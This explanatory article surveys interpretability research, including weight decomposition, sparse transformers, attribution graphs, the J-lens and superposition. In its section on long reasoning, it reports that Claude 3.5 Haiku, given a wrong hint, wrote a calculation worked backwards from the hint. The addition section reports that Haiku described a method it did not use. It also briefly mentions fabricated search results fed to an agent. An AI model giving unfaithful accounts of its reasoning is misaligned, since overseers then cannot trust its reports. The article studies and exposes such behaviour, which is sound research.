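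Many virtual weights may exist only because a network stores more features than its stream has independent directions. A stream of two numbers, for example, has only two independent directions. If a network stores three features in it, evenly spaced around a circle, each feature has a virtual weight of −0.5 on each of the other two, even if the features are unrelated. Interference weights are virtual weights that arise this way and are either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the AI company Anthropic publishes interpretability research, suggested that the prospects for reading whole networks may depend on whether researchers can ignore these weights.

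Turner, Wu and Batson identified specific interference weights in a trained transformer with one block and 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026). They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a second network that imitates the layer using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then calculated the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, more than a hundred times the number of parameters in the original model.

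They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions change without it:

effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Var(effect on the logits)

The variance here is over all possible next tokens, each weighted by its predicted probability, so a large push towards a token with a near-zero probability counts for little. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when researchers remove it. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful.

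In "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model suppress "utions", and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness rather than size, "T" came first and "E" second, both of which make sense after an uppercase "IN".

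Large weights can still be informative. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on Chinese characters and punctuation, which helped in interpreting it. The largest positive weights into a feature for line breaks were misleading. They came from positions in the text, as if the feature were counting tokens, but the same positions also acted on it through attention in the opposite direction, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

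Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, which means the model gave the correct next token about 1 percent less probability. Removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. This is a simplification, but it still leaves around 50 million virtual weights for a model with a single block. Turner and colleagues could not expect to remove many more without losing useful ones, because nearly half of the weights they sampled were helpful on average. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that better ones, perhaps languages or parts of speech, would need fewer connections.

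### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

The interpretability company Goodfire has tried to find better units in the weights themselves. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It splits each table of weights into simple pieces that add up to the original table:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product UVᵀ is a rank-one piece. The list V determines what the piece responds to in its input, the list U is what it adds to the output, and Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. The method allows more pieces than the table has rows or columns, so it can separate overlapping features.

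Pieces can add up to the original weights without being meaningful. The loan network's six hidden weights, for instance, can be split exactly into two rank-one pieces by unit or three by input. VPD chooses among the possible splits by looking for pieces that the model seldom needs. In an example from Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, removing the weights that store the fact that Paris is the capital of France should not change the model's predictions on text unrelated to Paris.

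A separate network estimates which pieces are needed. For every piece at every token, it gives a causal importance between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that removing the piece would change the output. A value of 0 means that one can remove it, wholly or partly, without any effect. To test these estimates, VPD multiplies every piece by a number called a mask:

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each mask can take any value from the piece's causal importance up to 1. An important piece therefore stays at full strength, while an unimportant one can be anywhere from fully off to fully on. The model's predictions should stay about the same for any combination of masks.

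This is stricter than switching off all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to some value and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the value unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to treat both as important. The rule also prevents a trivial solution in which VPD creates a separate piece for every training example and marks only that piece as important, because the other pieces spoil the result when the masks turn some of them back on.

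Nobody can try every combination, so VPD samples them in two ways. It picks some masks at random and finds others with an adversarial search, which repeatedly adjusts the masks to do as much damage to the output as possible. Training reduces a loss with five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Unimportant pieces that one can remove in most combinations |
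| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks the search finds | Unimportant pieces that one can remove even in the worst combinations |
| Importance minimality | High causal importance values | As few important pieces as possible for each token |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are important on many tokens, slightly more than in proportion | Separate pieces for separate jobs |
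| Delta-L2 | The size of Δ | Pieces that come close to the original table by themselves |

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four blocks and 67 million parameters. They split 24 of its weight tables into pieces, leaving out the token lists and the final output table. The model used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and on average only 205 were important at any one token. These pieces tend to respond to recognisable things, such as coordinating conjunctions or words about time.

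The pieces reproduce the model well when all of them are used, but less well when only the important ones are. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. With every piece at full strength and Δ left out, it was 2.72. It rose to 2.84 with random masks, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 with just the pieces marked as important. The original model had reached that range after 8 to 12 percent of its training, so the important pieces leave out much of what it learned afterwards. Still, an earlier attempt using a sparse autoencoder, another method for extracting features, recovered only 10 percent by the same measure, even though it replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and VPD replaced nearly the whole model.

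### Attention and a hand edit

Attention layers have been difficult to interpret partly because several heads can perform one function together. A head computes how much a token should draw on an earlier one by comparing a "query" from the later token with a "key" from the earlier one. VPD splits the query and key tables into pieces, so the score between two tokens becomes a sum over pairs of pieces, and researchers can examine each pair separately.

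In the model's second block, one query piece and one key piece are active on nearly every token. Together they direct attention in several heads to the tokens just before the current one. When Braun and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing most other query pieces made little difference. The same query piece also works with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks to find where the last stretch of text ended.

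Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and pairs with key pieces for "it" and "there". Together they detect phrases like "it is" and "there are", but not very well, since they sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The pieces show this error, which a description of their purpose would omit.

Braun and colleagues also changed a piece by hand to test whether it does what it seems to do. They chose one that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its output list with the direction for the letter "o". Without retraining, the model started predicting surprised faces, ":o", in place of other emoticons. Swapping one character for another everywhere wouldn't have worked, because colons have many other uses.

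Braun and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a conventional method that trains a small addition to a weight table. A LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near emoticons and in other text. One trained on 10 examples had fewer near emoticons but more elsewhere. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces. The experiment is therefore good evidence about one piece, but it doesn't show that most behaviours are so easy to edit.

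VPD's adversarial test also shows that the decomposition is still far from robust. A 20-step search for damaging masks shifted the predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of difference, and a 320-step search shifted them by 40. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore can't be removed without greatly changing the predictions. Braun and colleagues argue that requiring a perfect score might be too strict, since a thorough search can exploit random noise in parts that the model isn't using, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

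Even good pieces don't form a readable program. Predicting "her" after "The princess lost" involved 150 pieces, and Braun and colleagues could trace only the main paths between them. They measured how strongly one piece influences another but have not yet worked out the exact function that connects them through the MLP neurons. Some pieces are still hard to name, and some respond to several unrelated things. The model is also tiny compared with the ones behind modern chatbots.

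### Networks trained to be readable

All of this work starts with a network trained only to perform well. Another option is to train the network to be readable too. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections to trace. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing these circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, so the model depended on them.

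In a weight-sparse model, even a single weight can have a meaning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a substantial share of the nonzero weights, far more than in a similar ordinary language model. But making these models easier to interpret also makes them less capable. According to Turner and colleagues, larger models have a better trade-off between interpretability and capability. A replication by Drori found that small, tidy circuits can still misrepresent what the model computes. The OpenAI researchers also trained "bridges" that translate activations between an ordinary model and a sparse one, so that sparse models can be used to study existing ones.

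Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activations instead of the weights. They trained a five-block model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but all but the eight most active are set to zero at each token. Because so few are active at once, each neuron has to specialise.

A language model tested whether the neurons were readable. It wrote a description of each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 other texts would activate the neuron. It was right 87 percent of the time for the sparse model and 61 percent for an ordinary model with the same loss. Random guessing would give 50 percent. An ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse model reached only 67 percent, so the improvement came mainly from the limit on activity.

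The circuits were small too. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons were enough to recover 95 percent of that probability. Some respond to the words "something" and "to", one responds to hunger, and others make verbs about food more likely. Without those 11 neurons, the model kept about a fifth of its original probability for "eat", so they don't account for the whole prediction. In 14 of 15 other examples, Korznikov and colleagues reached 95 percent with fewer than about 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

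The price is a wider network. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions and fitted the loss with

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layer relative to the residual stream and K is the number of neurons allowed to act. Going from 64 active neurons to eight requires an MLP layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. Compared with an ordinary model that has no limit on activity, the cost is higher. The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons to match its loss. Korznikov and colleagues are hopeful about larger models because mixtures of experts already use very wide layers without a matching rise in computation, but they have tested the idea only on a small model of children's stories.

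When an ordinary MLP layer was trained to imitate a sparse one, each of its neurons ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse neurons. Because the sparse neurons were known, this is a rare case where we can see directly how much a compact network packs into one neuron.

A network's weights can also be readable from the start. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) set a network's initial weights to carry out a known algorithm for recognising textures, then trained it while limiting how far the weights could move. The weights keep roughly their original meaning, but the approach works only if somebody already knows a suitable algorithm, and nobody knows one for most of the tasks people give to language models.

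### Can a language model read the weights?

An AI system could perhaps read weights that people find too tedious to read. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could look at the weights of a small game-playing network and name the game. It also raised a small language model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 percent by directly editing 0.016 percent of the model's weights.

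In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) asked whether an LLM that succeeds at reading weights does so by following the computation or by recognising a familiar kind of network. In November 2026, Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights, written out as text, of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks. The prompts did not name the images or the classes.

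Claude did find real structure. It correctly identified the dataset behind two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 90 and 92 percent confidence. It also noticed two groups in the output weights, which correspond to vehicles and animals. Ahmed had stopped training another network after three updates, and Claude inferred from stored averages that there had been about three.

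Ahmed then rearranged the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network so that the vehicles were in different positions. Claude still found the two groups in their new places, but it named the classes as if they were in the usual order, so every name it gave to the vehicle outputs was wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the values inside each table, which destroyed what the network had learned, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45 percent confidence. It also guessed CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 percent accuracy for one trained on photographs of animals, and it named one output "frog" although a feature that raises that output responds most to trees.

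These errors suggest that Claude did some accurate local arithmetic and filled in the meaning from what it remembered about popular datasets. They don't refute the findings of Takehi and colleagues, who used a different model and, in the game experiment, labelled what each input represented. Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs. But the errors show why a correct answer about a familiar network is weak evidence that an AI system has understood the network's weights.

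Specialised training and tools may help language models read weights. Ahmed describes Weight Oracles, language models that other researchers trained for this task and let use ordinary code for some of the arithmetic. They reached up to 99 percent accuracy at simulating small transformers they had not seen before. Predicting a network's outputs this accurately is impressive, but a person can already get them by running the network.

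## Can one answer be traced through a large language model?

Describing a language model with only four blocks takes about 10,000 pieces, so a readable account of everything a chatbot has learned is a long way off. Explaining one answer is a smaller job because only part of the model matters for any one prompt. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a way to do this, called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and how strongly each one affected the others and the next token.

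### Building an attribution graph

Researchers start by training transcoders to imitate the model's MLP layers. Training penalises both differences from the real layer's output and having many features active at once. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. This makes the graphs shorter. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

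Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model that is only a rough copy of the original. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence.

To study one prompt, researchers make the copy exact for that prompt alone. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention, treating the proportions that each head computed as constants. They do the same with the rescaling steps. Then they add error nodes, which supply the difference between each MLP layer's output and the transcoder's. If an MLP layer adds 10 to some number in the stream and the features account for only 8 of it, an error node adds the other 2. The copy's output now matches the original's, but nobody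 can say what an error node represents, and no arrows in the graph lead into one.

With these parts frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of feature A on feature B = activation of A × weight from A to B

The weight combines all the direct routes from A to B, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention. If A has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, A contributes 2 to B's input. B's total input is the sum of the contributions from all earlier features, tokens and error nodes, and B activates if this total is above its threshold.

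Even a short prompt can have millions of these connections. A pruning algorithm keeps the ones with the most influence on the output, including indirect influence through other features. It typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The result often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand. In a prompt that asked for an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough.

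The graph describes the replacement model, which may get the same answer as the original model in a different way. To test the graph, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that make the names of capitals more likely. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin".

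Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing one group of features at a time. Without the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and Haiku named other state capitals. Without the features that promote capitals, Haiku gave completions that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This test was the most convincing because the two-step account predicts that specific answer, whereas damaging almost any important part of a model would spoil its answer.

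The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, so finding the state and then its capital is only part of the mechanism.

A medical example had a similar hidden step. Haiku read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, Haiku suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder problems it had also represented. This is close to the explanation a doctor would want for the suggestion. In another case, Haiku suggested asking a patient with signs of heart failure about chest pain, and the graph did not make clear whether Haiku had compared the possible diagnoses.

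### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The addition example is useful because people know several ways to add and can compare them with the circuit. Haiku correctly answered 95. When the researchers asked how it got that answer, it described the method children learn at school.

| | Method Haiku described | Circuit in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 | A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" promotes answers that end in 5 |
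| Size of the answer | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | Features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to one for "near 92" |
| Final step | Put the 9 before the 5 | Combine "near 92" with "ends in 5" to get 95 |
| Order | Ones first, then tens | Both paths at the same time |

The circuit has no step that carries a 1. Lindsey and colleagues also made a graph for the longer conversation, to check whether Haiku had switched methods when it explained itself, and found the same features. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations written by people, but learned to add in a separate process that gave it no such examples. The method Haiku described does give 95, so someone who only checked the arithmetic would have no reason to doubt that Haiku had used it.

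Interventions mostly supported the circuit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column and kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The account correctly separates the last digit from the rough size, but it can't yet predict the exact result of every intervention.

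The feature for adding 6 and 9 does the same job in very different texts, not only in sums. It was also active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. Haiku predicted 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

The researchers could also check their labels for addition features by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes in labels they had based on examples of text. For instance, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Features about refusals or medical symptoms can't be plotted this completely, so similar mistakes there would be harder to notice.

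### How often it works, and what it leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those graphs show only a small fraction of what the model did. When the method works, an experienced researcher can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, plus time for the interventions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

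Frozen attention causes some of the failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions. When asked to pick the year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The interventions can't fill this gap because Ameisen and colleagues froze attention during those too.

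Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. In one test, somebody asked for malware in a sentence with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

Graphs normally show only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature staying off. In conversations, Haiku's "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for familiar people switch them off. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, which lets the model answer. Researchers found this by comparing the prompt with one about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. A graph of the Jordan prompt alone would not have included these features unless someone had thought to add them.

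More generally, the replacement may not work in the same way as the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, the effects were similar one layer later but very different after many layers. Their case studies also tested groups of features rather than single ones, usually at the layer with the largest effect. The interventions are therefore good evidence for the broad steps, such as Texas before Austin, but weaker evidence for individual arrows.

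### Tracing the model's own neurons

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular models with public weights, but the method still requires trained transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers need transcoders. Tracing the model's own neurons requires no extra training, and it produces no error nodes because nothing in the model has been replaced.

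They tested this on grammar, using Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the tests included harder sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Arora and colleagues measured the model's preference as the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They then scored each neuron's contribution by comparing a sentence with a partner in which the noun changed between singular and plural:

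score = (activation on the sentence − activation on its partner) × (change in preference per unit of activation)

To calculate the last factor, they used RelP, which treats attention, rescaling and the neurons' nonlinearities as constants for that sentence. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, which calculates how the output depends on every part at the same time. The method it replaced, Integrated Gradients, needed ten passes in their tests and gave worse circuits in almost all settings.

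The highest-scoring neurons form the circuit. Arora and colleagues then went back to the original model, set every other neuron to its average activation, and calculated

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing) ÷ (preference of the full model − preference with nothing)

where "with nothing" means that all the neurons are at their averages. If the full model preferred the right verb by 5, the circuit by 4.8 and the fully averaged model by 1, faithfulness would be 3.8 ÷ 4 = 0.95. They also ran the opposite test, averaging out the circuit and keeping everything else. This score should be close to 0, since a high one would mean that they had missed neurons that could do the job.

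About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Circuits made from the features of sparse autoencoders were about as small and as faithful, so the autoencoders gave no advantage here. Autoencoders did better in earlier comparisons partly because researchers looked at the numbers an MLP layer sends to the stream, each of which mixes many neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The main comparison used only one ready-made set of autoencoders, but additional tests on two Gemma models supported the same conclusion.

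Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and changing them changed the model's answer. This supports Anthropic's result because it comes from a different model and doesn't depend on transcoders. But a small circuit can still be hard to understand, because someone has to find out what its neurons respond to, and a neuron that helps to choose between "is" and "are" may have unrelated uses elsewhere.

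### Turning activations into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that attaches words to activations without hand labelling (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). A small change to the residual stream in a middle layer passes through the remaining layers and affects the final stream at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one entry for each pairing of a number in the middle-layer stream with a number in the final stream.

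On a single prompt, the table depends heavily on what the model happens to be doing there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of earlier and later positions:

J = average of (change in the final stream ÷ change in this layer's stream)

Multiplying an activation by J and then by the model's usual output table gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

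Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens gives "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in the stream, so researchers can measure how much of "spider" and "ant" an activation contains and swap the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. This swap changed the answer to "6". On 50 similar two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the answer expected for the replacement 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

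The swap would prove little about an intermediate step if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers at different depths. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed "8". Steps also appeared in order when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, with 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the J-lens ranking in successively later layers.

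These directions account for less than 10 percent of the variation in activations at any layer, but they have a disproportionately large effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues built representations of hidden steps without using the J-lens, then split each into a part made up of J-lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the J-lens directions, swapping it changed the answer as predicted in only 6 percent of trials.

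They call the expressible part a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. For tracing, it matters more that much of the computation happens outside the workspace. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another task, the model broke lines at roughly the right length, but numbers appeared in the J-lens only when a question required it to report or use the count.

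A word missing from the J-lens is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using the information. The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Even a clear reading such as "spider" identifies a step without showing how the model got from there to "8". An attribution graph might show that, but producing one takes far more work.

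### What open models add

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the work. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The basic results therefore don't depend entirely on Anthropic's access to its own models.

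In *J-space, open models*, Elie tested the J-lens on several other models. An AI agent ran the experiments almost autonomously and wrote most of the article. Elie checked the results with the agent and says he is not an expert in the field. The experiments found the same three groups of layers that Anthropic had found: early layers close to the input, a long middle band, and a few late layers close to the output.

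They also measured how long a small change in the stream continues to affect the output. In texts of 128 tokens, the effect of changes in the middle band seemed to fade little between 12 and 96 tokens later, but this was partly because the texts were short. In a Qwen model, the effect at 96 tokens was 56 percent of the effect at 12 in the short texts, but only 26 percent in texts of 4,096 tokens, where it kept fading steadily after that. These results suggest that the workspace doesn't generally hold its contents unchanged through a long answer, but they are averages over ordinary text, so a model may still keep one important fact available for longer.

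### Long reasoning and agents

An attribution graph explains one token. If each graph takes one to two hours to go through, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours. A researcher would choose a few important tokens, but would first have to know which ones. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that tracing reasoning thousands of words long would require a better method and perhaps help from AI in interpreting the results. In their later survey, Barez and colleagues still warned that larger models develop reasoning that researchers cannot yet trace.

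Part of tracing an answer is easier when the model writes out its reasoning, because the intermediate steps are in the text. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the strongest J-lens directions hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They think writing the steps down reduces the model's need to hold them internally.

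The written steps may still be misleading, as Haiku's account of its addition was. In another test, Anthropic gave Haiku a hard calculation and a wrong hint about the answer. Haiku wrote what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to the hinted answer. Tracing one well-chosen token was enough to reveal this, so graphs can help spot-check long reasoning even when nobody can trace all of it.

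The record of an agent's work also includes search results, program outputs and other text from outside the model. The J-lens is better suited to scanning such long records, because once researchers have computed the average table for each layer, they can apply it at every token with little computation. When Sonnet 4.5 received fabricated search results, for example, the J-lens gave words such as "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which did not necessarily appear in the model's answer. Investigators can use such readings to decide where to look. They would need further experiments, such as removing the representation and rerunning the rest of the task, to find out whether it influenced something the agent did thousands of tokens later.

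## Why do learned groups of factors resist plain description?

Attribution graphs and weight decompositions are readable only if researchers can say what each part responds to, and often they can't. Sometimes the cause is how the network stores information. Several concepts may share the same neurons, or several neurons may together perform one function, and better tools can often resolve this. Other difficulties would remain even with a perfect list of everything the network represents. The network may group things in ways that people don't, or its decision may depend on so many small factors that no short list of reasons is accurate.

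### Concepts that share neurons

Suppose a network has to represent three concepts, A, B and C, with only two neurons, which in this example can take negative values. It can give each concept a direction, meaning the pair of values the two neurons take when only that concept is present:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

These pairs, drawn as arrows, point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. A later layer reads a concept back by multiplying each of the two neurons' values by the corresponding number in that concept's pair, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero.

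| Concepts present | Values of the two neurons | Totals for A, B, C | After cutting negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In this small example of superposition, the network recovers a concept exactly when it appears alone. When two concepts appear together, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three appear, they cancel out. A researcher who studied only the first neuron would see it respond to all three concepts and might find no sensible label for it.

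The arrangement works well if the concepts rarely occur together. If each is present 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, then exactly one is present in 95 percent of the cases where at least one is. If each is present half the time, that figure falls to 43 percent.

Training can find such arrangements by itself, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed with a very small model:

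x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature strengths, and W is a table of weights that converts it into a shorter list. Wᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns swapped, expands the shorter list back to the original length, and b is a list of constants. In the triangle example, W contains the three directions and b is zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x, and errors on important features count for more.

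Superposition appeared when there were more features than dimensions and each feature was usually absent. With five features and two dimensions, a model whose features were often present stored only the two most important. When features were absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. Superposition also required the ReLU step, because without it errors like the −0.5s in the table would remain and outweigh any benefit from overlap. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

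The evidence from real networks is less direct, since nobody has the true list of their features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the activations for separate concepts add up, as this kind of storage requires. Adding an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gave a result close to its activations for a picture of both. This was true across ten examples, but adding the pictures' pixels didn't have the same effect. These results don't show that the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, because concepts can add up even when it doesn't.

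*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) suggests that large language models use strong superposition, because toy models with strong superposition show a steady fall in loss as they get wider, much as language models do. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the comparison with real models treats each token as one feature and examines only the final output table. They add that neurons can respond to unrelated things for reasons other than superposition, and that nobody has measured how much of this behavior in a trained model is due to superposition.

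Where overlap is the problem, tools can do a lot about it. If only a few features are active at a time, it is often possible to recover them from a much shorter list of numbers, a result known as compressed sensing. A sparse autoencoder applies the idea to a network's activations. It is a second network that rewrites them as a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its training minimises

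(error in the reconstructed activations)² + λ × (activity in the dictionary)

where λ sets how strongly training favours having few active entries.

Sparse methods can make representations much easier for people to understand. In a word intrusion test, participants see several words that score highly on one dimension of a representation, plus one that doesn't belong, and try to pick the odd one out. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues in which a sparse method raised the success rate from 46 to 92 percent.

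Another option is to work around the overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid the interference weights that overlap creates.

Some overlap is permanent because the network hasn't kept the distinction between the features, so no tool can recover it. When two features, a and b, usually occurred together and the toy model had room for only one, it stored their combination, (a + b)/√2, and dropped the difference between them.

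### Jobs that several neurons share

Ablating one neuron at a time can give the impression that none of them matters, if others can do the same job. In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire published a search for groups of neurons that work together in Llama 3.1 8B, without deciding in advance what the groups should do. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran the model on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last token of each prompt, they gave every MLP neuron a score:

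score = |activation × change in the log-probability of the top prediction per unit of activation|

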